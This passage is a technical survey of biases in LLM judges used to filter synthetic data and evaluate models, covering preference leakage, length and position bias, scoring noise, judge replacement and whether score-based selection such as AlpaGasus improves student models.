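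A judge's choices can influence a student even if the student never reads the judge's text, as the 5.2% for preference optimisation suggests. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) isolated this effect in an extreme case. Small student models wrote lists of numbers or made-up syllables. A judge built on the same base model, but given a preference for a particular animal, scored the lists, and training rewarded the student for high scores. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, task and animals, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal.

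The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. The judge's score was the probability it gave to the list, not a rubric score. The experiment is therefore a reason to test filters for such effects, but it doesn't show that ordinary filters have them.

### Which remedies work?

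Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured error bias, which is how much more often the judge errs in favour of the related model than against it. Suppose the judge picks the related model's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons that model should have lost, and rejects it in 12 of 100 that model should have won. The error bias is then 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points.

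| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the bias from held-out comparisons that are similar, then adjusts the judge's verdict to offset it. It worked much better than applying the same correction everywhere, probably because the bias varies between kinds of question. But a developer needs suitable comparisons for each kind, and a lower error bias doesn't guarantee fewer errors overall, because the judge may still err equally often in both directions.

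It is also unclear which bias the test measured. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, but the appendix describes pairs of one answer by GPT-4 and one by its student, which would mainly test self-preference. Whichever bias it measured, paraphrasing isn't a dependable remedy, because it failed here even though rewriting the answers had reduced leakage in the style experiment.

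The alternative is to exclude related models as judges. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge that comes from the same company as the model it is scoring. For synthetic data, the generator's family matters too. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes judges from the families of both the generator and the student model trained on its data. Its judges also grade each answer against the source article, since grading against the generator's answer would reward a student for imitating the generator.

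Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, apply a similar rule to systems that learn to rank stories. One judge's scores guide training, and a judge from another model family measures the final result. They don't use the second judge to tune the system or choose between versions, because repeated selection by its scores would gradually fit the system to that judge's preferences. A developer who filters synthetic data can do the same by reserving one unrelated judge for the final comparison of student models.

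A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent, because it may have been trained on the generator's text or favour the same style. Comparing the reserved judge's preferences with people's on a few hundred pairs of the student models' answers would show whether the judge still favours one student.

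## Do longer texts get higher scores?

Length bias, a judge's preference for the longer of two equally good texts, is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more useful information. A reply that explains how to return shoes and gives the deadline is longer than one that omits the deadline, but also more useful.

People tend to like longer answers too. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes how researchers read 50 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had compared. In 33 of them, both answers followed the instruction about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. The researchers agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%, so most of the models' preference for length matched people's.

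Longer answers still score higher with recent judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions and judge all the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, and a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. In simulated conversations with patients, doubling the length was associated with 0.68 to 1.23 extra points. These figures control for which model wrote the answer. But completeness was one of the five criteria, so they reflect both length bias and credit that the longer answers deserved.

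### Three ways to separate length from content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The padding added no content, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer version minus the share in which it picked the shorter one, so a judge that always picks the longer version scores +1. In another 25 pairs, one answer was cut short, which made it worse. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't favour padding could recognise useful length. A weakness of the first test is that padding can make a text tedious, in which case a good judge should prefer the shorter version.

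Another method uses ordinary answers that people have already compared. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as a difference in accuracy:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

If a judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs in which they prefer the longer answer and 60% of those in which they prefer the shorter one, the difference of 20 points is its length bias. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100, and one that guessed would score 0. This measure depends on the human choices being right, and it can mislead if one group of pairs is harder to judge than the other. *AudioJudge* (2025) avoided part of this problem by using only pairs that people had rated as ties. Every model it tested on spoken answers preferred the longer answer.

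The third method is statistical control, which estimates how much length contributed to the verdicts and removes that contribution.

### The correction in AlpacaEval

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge normally compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In 2024, both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could raise or lower a model's score by asking it for longer or shorter answers. The baseline model, compared with its own standard answers, won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

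Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. The length term is

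φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how strongly length affected the verdicts on that model. The tanh function levels off, so making an answer even longer matters less once it is already much longer than the baseline's.

After fitting the regression, the researchers set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.8. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.4), or 60%, with the length term and logistic(−0.4), or 40%, without it.

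With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This small increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The correction can remove deserved credit. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more information, the regression still attributes those wins to length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that longer answers win mainly for this reason, according to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

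If the correction had removed mostly deserved credit, the ranking should have become less like people's, but it became slightly more like theirs. This supports using the correction to rank models, but it doesn't show that the correction is fair to any single answer. The regression can also give undeserved credit. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, its ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but its corrected win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. A developer who filters single texts would do better to look for the bias directly than to adjust each score by a formula.

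### Do newer judges still favour length?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011. The researchers concluded that length bias has become a minor concern in standard pairwise comparisons, but caution that they used only one prompt and one measure, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off.

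Five of those judges also took Soumik's padding test, with very different results:

| Judge | Padding test (−1 to +1) | Correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The padding test is better evidence about length bias than the correlation because it holds content roughly constant. If better answers tend to be longer, an accurate judge without length bias should still choose the longer answer somewhat more often, so it is odd that all 21 correlations are so close to zero.

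But with only 50 pairs, chance could move a padding score by nearly 0.3 in either direction. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 amounts to a margin of six pairs, so it is only weak evidence that the model favours brevity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) later found that padding still affected some judges, with measured bias ranging from 0.547 for the weakest judge to about 0.13 for MiniMax's models.

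Other results suggest that some judges don't reward length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), answers with the top score of 7 were shorter on average than those with a 6. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the paper's own models but didn't score higher for it. *H-MSAE* (2026), a method for selecting training data, includes a safeguard because DEITA, a widely used quality scorer, can favour shorter examples. A developer therefore needs to measure the direction of a judge's length bias before correcting for it.

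### Is the bias weaker when texts are scored separately?

Most of these judges saw several answers at once, unlike a typical filter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared judging answers in pairs with scoring them separately, using four open judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters. After a judge rejected an answer, another model rewrote that answer in wordier, more complex language, and the judge repeated the evaluation. In pairwise comparison, the judges switched to the wordier answer 35.2% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewritten answer overtook the other only 9.25% of the time.

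Pointwise scoring therefore seems safer, but the lower figure doesn't mean that a filter would make as few mistakes. If the rewrite raises an answer's score from 3 to 4 and the other answer has a 5, the order stays the same, but the rewritten answer now passes a cut-off of 4. A better test for a filter would count how many padded texts cross the cut-off.

Pointwise scores can also rise with length. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which measured judges' bias towards their own text, ratings rose with length both overall and for each quality. Like Ansari and colleagues' ratings, these don't separate the effect of length from that of content, so it is still unclear how much length bias remains in current judges' pointwise scores.

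### A preference for answers that look informative

A judge that seems to favour length may instead favour detail, even when the detail is wrong. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias and studied it in judges that compare answers to questions about images. They define informativeness as how much an answer adds to a minimal reply in facts, explanations, context or examples.

In one case, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the image. One answer says so. The other gives a name and claims that it is carved into a bench. People preferred the first answer and the judge preferred the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly replied that the name couldn't be determined.

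The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then calculated informativeness bias the same way as length bias, taking the judge's accuracy when the better answer was more informative and subtracting its accuracy when the better answer was less informative.

| Judge | Length bias | Informativeness bias | Informativeness bias at equal length |
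|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 26.7 | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9 | 40.6 | 33.7 |

When the better answer was less informative, GPT-4o chose it only 26.3% of the time. Those pairs may well be harder, since the judge has to find the error in the image, but difficulty alone would only push accuracy towards 50%, so GPT-4o apparently favored the extra detail.

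For the last column, GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer by repeating or rewording it, without adding information, until the two answers differed in length by no more than five words. Most of the informativeness bias remained, so it isn't just a preference for length. The paper also concludes that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias, which is plausible but goes beyond this experiment. Testing that would require making the answers equally informative and checking whether the length bias disappeared.

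Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into a reference, and compare the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 45.3%, still below chance, and its length bias fell to 20.3 points.

The study covers only image questions, but a similar problem arises in synthetic dialogues. A support agent who invents a 30-day refund deadline sounds more informative than one who offers to check. Shortening the reply wouldn't remove the invented deadline, and a judge can catch it only if the prompt contains the company's policy.

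### What length bias does to a dataset

Suppose a dataset has 500 texts of 100 words and 500 of 300 words, all equally good, so the mean length is 200 words. The judge keeps 40% of the short texts and 60% of the long ones, which leaves 200 short texts and 300 long ones. The new mean is

(200 × 100 + 300 × 300) / 500 = 220 words

A 10% increase would be easy to overlook, but as with the templated replies described earlier, the effect would compound if each student reproduced these proportions in the next dataset and the same judge filtered it. Each round would multiply the ratio of long to short texts by 1.5.

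| Rounds of filtering | Share of long texts | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 words |
| 1 | 60% | 220 words |
| 2 | 69% | 238 words |
| 3 | 77% | 254 words |
| 5 | 88% | 277 words |

The mean can't go above 300 here because the example has only two lengths. A real generator could keep writing longer texts. That would be a particular problem for naturalness, since people often answer each other in a few words.

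Models trained repeatedly on judged data have grown wordier. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model judged its own answers and trained on the results for three rounds, and its answers became longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended this method and found that models became excessively verbose unless the researchers controlled length when choosing the training pairs. Both papers used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which train a model on what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Ordinary filtering provides only examples to imitate, so it might increase length less.

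The growth can be much larger in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained directly on a judge's scores for its answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the mean answer length rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on finance tasks to about 4,900 with every judge tested on those tasks, close to the limit of 5,000. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but by the end of training, between 35% and 96% of the answers were cut off.

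A single round of selection can shift length in either direction. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared subsets of 10,000 examples chosen by different methods, whose mean response length ranged from 115 to 317 tokens. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), methods that kept the texts to which a model assigned the highest probability selected responses averaging 9,800 tokens and rejected ones averaging 15,400. The researchers attribute this to the length of the individual reasoning steps, not to total length.

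Strict selection can shift the length of the preferred answers much more than mild selection. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The better answer was the shorter one in 40.3% of all pairs. One selection method raised this to 80.6% when it kept a tenth of the pairs, but only to 41.7% when it kept nine tenths. The method estimated each pair's influence on training instead of using a judge, so these figures don't show how much selection by rubric scores would distort length.

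Developers can measure the drift in their own data by comparing mean text length before and after filtering. If the mean has changed, people can rate a sample of short and long texts to find out whether the longer ones deserved to pass more often. The sample needs good short texts and bad long ones, because without them a judge that only rewarded length would look accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a test set on which a rule based only on length matched the labels better than the judge did.

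## Does the score change with order, repetition or a new judge?

Unlike length, a text's position in the prompt, the number of times a developer runs the judge and the choice of judge model are not properties of the text. If changing any of these changes the score of an identical text, part of the score has nothing to do with quality.

### Order in pairwise comparison

Researchers measure position bias with a swap test. The judge compares texts A and B twice, first with A shown first and then with B shown first. The verdict is consistent if the judge picks the same text both times, and flipped if it picks the other text the second time.

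Yang and colleagues ran this swap test on eight judges: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four releases of MiniMax's M2 series. They measured accuracy on four datasets but ran the swap test only on LLMBar, whose 419 pairs are designed to be hard to judge. Verdicts flipped in 32.0% of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model and in 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. More accurate judges flipped less, but the newest MiniMax release flipped the most in its family. More accurate judges were also less swayed by padding in the test described earlier.

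If a developer uses a judge with a flip rate of 14.7% to label 10,000 preference pairs, showing each pair once, order decides about 1,470 of the labels. If one text in each of these pairs is better, the judge is wrong in one of the two orders, so choosing the order at random would produce about 735 wrong labels from this effect alone. Ordinary pairs may flip less often than LLMBar's.

A flip could also be random, since a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the input stays the same. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) checked this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open-weight judges. Repeating the same order changed none of the verdicts on 100 pairs, while swapping the texts changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge, so order clearly caused the flips in that test.

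For less stable judges, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the random changes:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a plain repeat

If swapping the order of two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the comparison in the same order changes 9%, the excess is 3 percentage points. By this measure, swapping the answers in 439 pairs hardly affected five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But each pair combined a preferred and a rejected answer from existing training data, so many of the choices may have been easy, and position bias tends to be strongest when two texts are nearly equal.

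The same study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, which would make them attractive for labelling large datasets. However, all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

Slightly older judges can strongly favor one position. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time, although the order was random and people chose it almost exactly half the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In both orders, the model chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these pairs and whichever came first for only one.

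Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of first-position choices was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2. This measure can miss flips that go in both directions. A judge that picked the first text in both orders for half the pairs, and the second text in both orders for the other half, would score 0 even though order decided every verdict. Developers who create preference labels should also look at the flip rate.

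### Averaging both orders or discarding flips

The easiest precaution is to randomise the order. This stops position bias from systematically favouring one generator, though it doesn't make any single label more accurate. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always placed the reference answer first and acknowledges that a position preference could have shifted its win rates.

A developer who runs the judge in both orders can average the results. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when B comes first. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 60%, so A wins. If the judge returns only a verdict, without a probability, two conflicting verdicts count as a tie. A tie works for comparing generators, because each gets half a win, but it can't serve as a preference label.

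The alternative is to discard every pair that flips. With a flip rate of 14.7%, the developer gets 8,530 labels from 20,000 judgements. The remaining labels should be more accurate. In Shaik and colleagues' study, the judges' first verdicts were correct on 60% to 69% of consistent pairs but only 47% to 51% of pairs that flipped. If a judge flips on 40% of pairs, and is right on 65% of the consistent pairs and 49% of the others, discarding the flips raises the accuracy of the labels from 58.6% to 65%. More than a third of the labels would still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

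Discarding flips also changes which pairs remain. In their study of family preference, Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of pairs had different winners in the two orders. They counted these pairs as ties, which removed the effect of position but also made any real preference look weaker. When they kept only the consistent pairs, the measured preference for a judge's own family roughly tripled. The higher figure isn't necessarily the correct one, because some judges contributed far more consistent pairs than others. In training data, discarding flips would probably remove the close comparisons, so the student would learn mostly from pairs with an obvious difference.

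Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which verdicts would flip when the order was swapped, using the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair that would flip and one that wouldn't, the predictor rated the first as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time. A developer could then swap only the pairs likely to flip, but this requires an open-weight judge, and the study didn't measure how many calls it would save.

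### Order in pointwise scoring

When a judge scores one text at a time, there is no pair of texts to reorder, but the score levels in the rubric can be reordered. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) ran judges at temperature 0, kept the texts fixed and changed the prompt. Their standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. Another version added a reference answer with a score of 5.

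The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench, a general test of text generation.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letter grades | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
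| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer added | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

Most changes were small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points. But even one point can move a text across a filter's cut-off. The percentages of changed scores also include any that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

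Reordering the rubric's levels can bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the levels reversed and to 0.595 with the levels in random order. Li and colleagues nevertheless advise against random order, saying that it tends to harm every judge. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B but not for GPT-4o. The best order apparently has to be found by testing each judge.

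The reference answer had the largest effect on most judges. A reference with full marks generally brought scores closer to human ratings, while one with a score from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards its own. The researchers started the project after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a prompt for a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated answers shift. A developer who adds a mediocre example dialogue to clarify the rubric could shift scores in the same way.

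*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbering so that 1 meant excellent. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score on 98% of plain repeats, but on only 81% after the scale was reversed and the scores converted back. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference that can't be seen without the plain repeats. For six of the seven judges, the largest effect was on coherence or relevance. The smallest was on factual consistency, perhaps because a judge can check facts against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence.

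Some judges seem to treat the rubric as a multiple-choice question and favour scores listed in certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the levels so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position about 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

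When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. Depending on the judge and dataset, moving a criterion from its best to its worst position changed its average score by 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The largest change for a single criterion was 0.80. The tests included coherence and, for stories, empathy. This gives developers another reason to score each criterion separately.

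If every text gets the same prompt, these effects are partly a constant shift that a suitable cut-off can correct for. A change halfway through a dataset is a greater danger. A developer who reorders the rubric after scoring 50,000 dialogues should score those dialogues again.

### Repeated runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how judgments vary when only the order of the answers in the prompt changes. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, ran at temperature 1 and compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. They also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

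On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but both judges exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% mixes position bias with random variation. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to technical causes in OpenAI's service, such as rounding. The random order is at least as plausible an explanation, because the rate on one question was still 50%, as it would be for a judge that always picked the first answer.

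The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, since "answer A" won on 72% of the questions. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, so it may have preferred that answer wherever it appeared. *BayesJudge* found that the same model favoured the second text when judging summaries. Whichever text came second won in 273 pairs, and whichever came first won in 27.

Pointwise scores also varied between runs. A single score typically differed from the answer's average by about 0.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If one answer scores 8 and another scores 9 in single runs, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better. Yagubyan calculates that 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise, but that share would be lower in an ordinary dataset, because these answers were nearly all good, averaging about 9.3, and differed little in quality.

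Averaging reduces random variation but not bias. Suppose a judge overrates a text by *b* points on average and its single scores typically vary by *s* points. The typical error of an average of *n* runs is

√(b² + s² / n)

With a bias of 0.5 and a variation of 0.6, the error is 0.78 for one run, 0.58 for four and 0.52 for 16. More runs bring the error closer to 0.5 but never below it.

Majority votes have the same limit. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs on average, or 110,000 calls for 10,000 pairs. Three runs were enough for the 14 easiest questions, but even 50 weren't enough for the 15 hardest. But the majority is only the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong. In five of 20 tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict.

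Repeated runs can only correct errors that vary between them. Xu and colleagues found that using ten different rubric orders improved agreement with people, while running one order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement. At temperature 0, the ten identical prompts produced nearly identical scores. For the judges that benefited from different orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement. Yang and colleagues likewise gained little from having one judge vote several times, because it kept making the same errors.

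### A new judge

Developers also replace their judges, because a newer model is better or cheaper or because a company withdraws the old one. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a new judge can change the scores. The team had seven open models each write 2,090 synthetic therapy dialogues based on real patients' questionnaires, and called the collection SQPsychConv. Four judges scored the therapist on nine skills, including emotional validation and simple language, with a maximum total of 18 points. Two psychotherapists scored a much smaller sample of five dialogues per generator.

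| Generator | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Psychotherapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 17.80 | 17.40 | **16.27** | **16.11** | 14.8 |
| Gemma 3 | **17.91** | 17.00 | 16.04 | 15.72 | **15.3** |
| Nemotron | 17.81 | **17.54** | 16.03 | 16.06 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.58 | 16.11 | 15.77 | 15.95 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Large | 16.82 | 16.37 | 15.52 | 15.73 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 16.95 | 16.23 | 14.80 | 15.47 | 13.8 |
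| QwQ | 17.08 | 16.09 | 14.65 | 15.59 | 11.3 |

Gemini rated Gemma's dataset best, DeepSeek rated Nemotron's best, and both OpenAI models rated Command A's best. A developer choosing a generator could therefore have picked any of the three, depending on the judge. The psychotherapists ranked Nemotron only sixth, but their ranking is also uncertain because there were only five dialogues per generator and the two raters agreed only moderately.

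The judges also differed in strictness. Gemini's scores averaged 17.4 and GPT-4o's 15.6. With a cut-off of 16.5, all seven datasets would pass under Gemini, three under DeepSeek and none under either OpenAI model. A real filter would apply the cut-off to single dialogues rather than whole datasets, but the share of dialogues it kept would still change a lot from judge to judge.

As with the offsets from human scores described earlier, subtracting a constant wouldn't make the two judges' scores match. Gemini scored Mistral Large's dialogues 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o did and QwQ's 2.4 points higher. Subtracting the average difference of 1.8 from Gemini's scores would make them too low for Mistral Large and too high for QwQ.

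*LLM Judges as Raters* found a similar problem with essays scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. In an exploratory analysis, the judges as a group compressed the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low.

Judges may also use different parts of a scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one judge may use all five scores while another effectively uses only 3, 4 and 5. Discarding texts that score below 3 would remove the worst texts with the first judge and nothing with the second.

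A developer who switches to a more capable judge still needs to set a new cut-off, and the new judge may not be more accurate on the developer's own kind of text. When Yang and colleagues replaced the smallest Qwen3 judge with the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but stayed at about 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. Successive MiniMax releases did not reliably improve on any of the four datasets.

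Correcting for leniency can put several judges on a common scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of models' abilities, estimated the leniency of five judges jointly and subtracted it from their scores. Changing the judge could shift a model's estimated ability by 0.36 units before this correction and by at most 0.06 after it. Any other judge would need its own leniency estimate.

When replacing the judge in a filter, a developer can have both the old and the new judge score a few hundred held-out texts. If the old judge passed 60% of them, choosing a cut-off at which the new judge also passes about 60% would keep the dataset the same size. But the two judges might pass different texts. If their decisions were unrelated, only about 36% of the texts would pass both. Having people rate these texts too would show which judge chose better, and the developer could then set the new cut-off by how many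 bad texts it lets through.

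## Does selecting data by score produce a better model?

A judge's scores can match human ratings and still be a poor guide to which texts will improve the student model. A thousand excellent dialogues about the same refund add little after the first few dozen, even if each deserves a 5. People might give a low score to an angry customer's half-finished sentences and typing errors, but a student model trained without such messages may handle them badly. Agreement with human ratings and usefulness for training therefore need separate tests.

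In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, for example, refining the question-and-answer pairs raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but models that looked up answers in them were no more accurate (0.748, against 0.767 with the unrefined pairs). One likely reason is that the refining mostly changed wording. It left about two thirds of the pairs unchanged, and fewer than 1% of the rewrites changed a number or a term.

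Better wording doesn't help much when a model is only looking up facts. It could still help a student model that learns to write by imitating the text, so this result doesn't show that selecting by score is useless for training.

### A fair test

A developer can test whether the scores help by training two models in the same way, one on the selected texts and one on a random sample of equal size from the same pool. Training the second model on the whole pool instead would mix the effects of data quality and quantity.

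Random samples also differ from one another, so comparing a selection method with just one isn't enough. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained Llama 3 8B separately on each of five random samples of 10,000 examples from one pool. The resulting models' benchmark averages ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A selection method could therefore beat the lowest-scoring sample by two points without being better than random selection.

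Because of preference leakage, the evaluator should also be unrelated to the judge that chose the texts. Benchmarks with right answers avoid this problem, but they measure little about tone, so people or an unrelated judge must rate it.

### AlpaGasus

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score all 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. They asked it to rate the accuracy of each response but didn't describe what each score meant. They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes, compared with 80 on the full dataset.

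GPT-4 then compared the students' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, with each pair presented in both orders. On all four sets, it preferred the students trained on the selected examples to those trained on the full dataset. It also preferred them to students trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples.

GPT-4 wasn't an independent evaluator, because OpenAI had made GPT-4, ChatGPT and the model that wrote Alpaca's responses. GPT-4 may have rewarded the same features in the student models' answers that ChatGPT had rewarded in the data.

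To see whether the result depended on ChatGPT, the researchers repeated the selection with Anthropic's Claude 2. A student model trained on the roughly 8,000 examples it selected still beat one trained on a random sample of the same size. Bias between models from the same company can't explain this result, though Claude 2 and GPT-4 may both give high scores to the same styles.

Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter student models' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on selected examples won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64. A split that uneven would rarely arise by chance. However, the other model was trained on the full dataset, so the human ratings don't show whether a model trained on a random sample would have done as well.

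The benchmarks do include that comparison. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Benchmark | 9,229 random examples | 9,229 selected examples | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |
| Average | 26.6 | 27.7 | 27.9 |

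Models trained on the selected examples beat those trained on random ones on every benchmark, at both model sizes, but some of the gaps are tiny. On HumanEval, the gap is one problem out of 164. Models trained on the full dataset had the highest average at both sizes because they did clearly better on MMLU. On the benchmarks, selection mainly reduced the amount of training needed. The evidence that it made the model better comes from the preferences of GPT-4 and three people.

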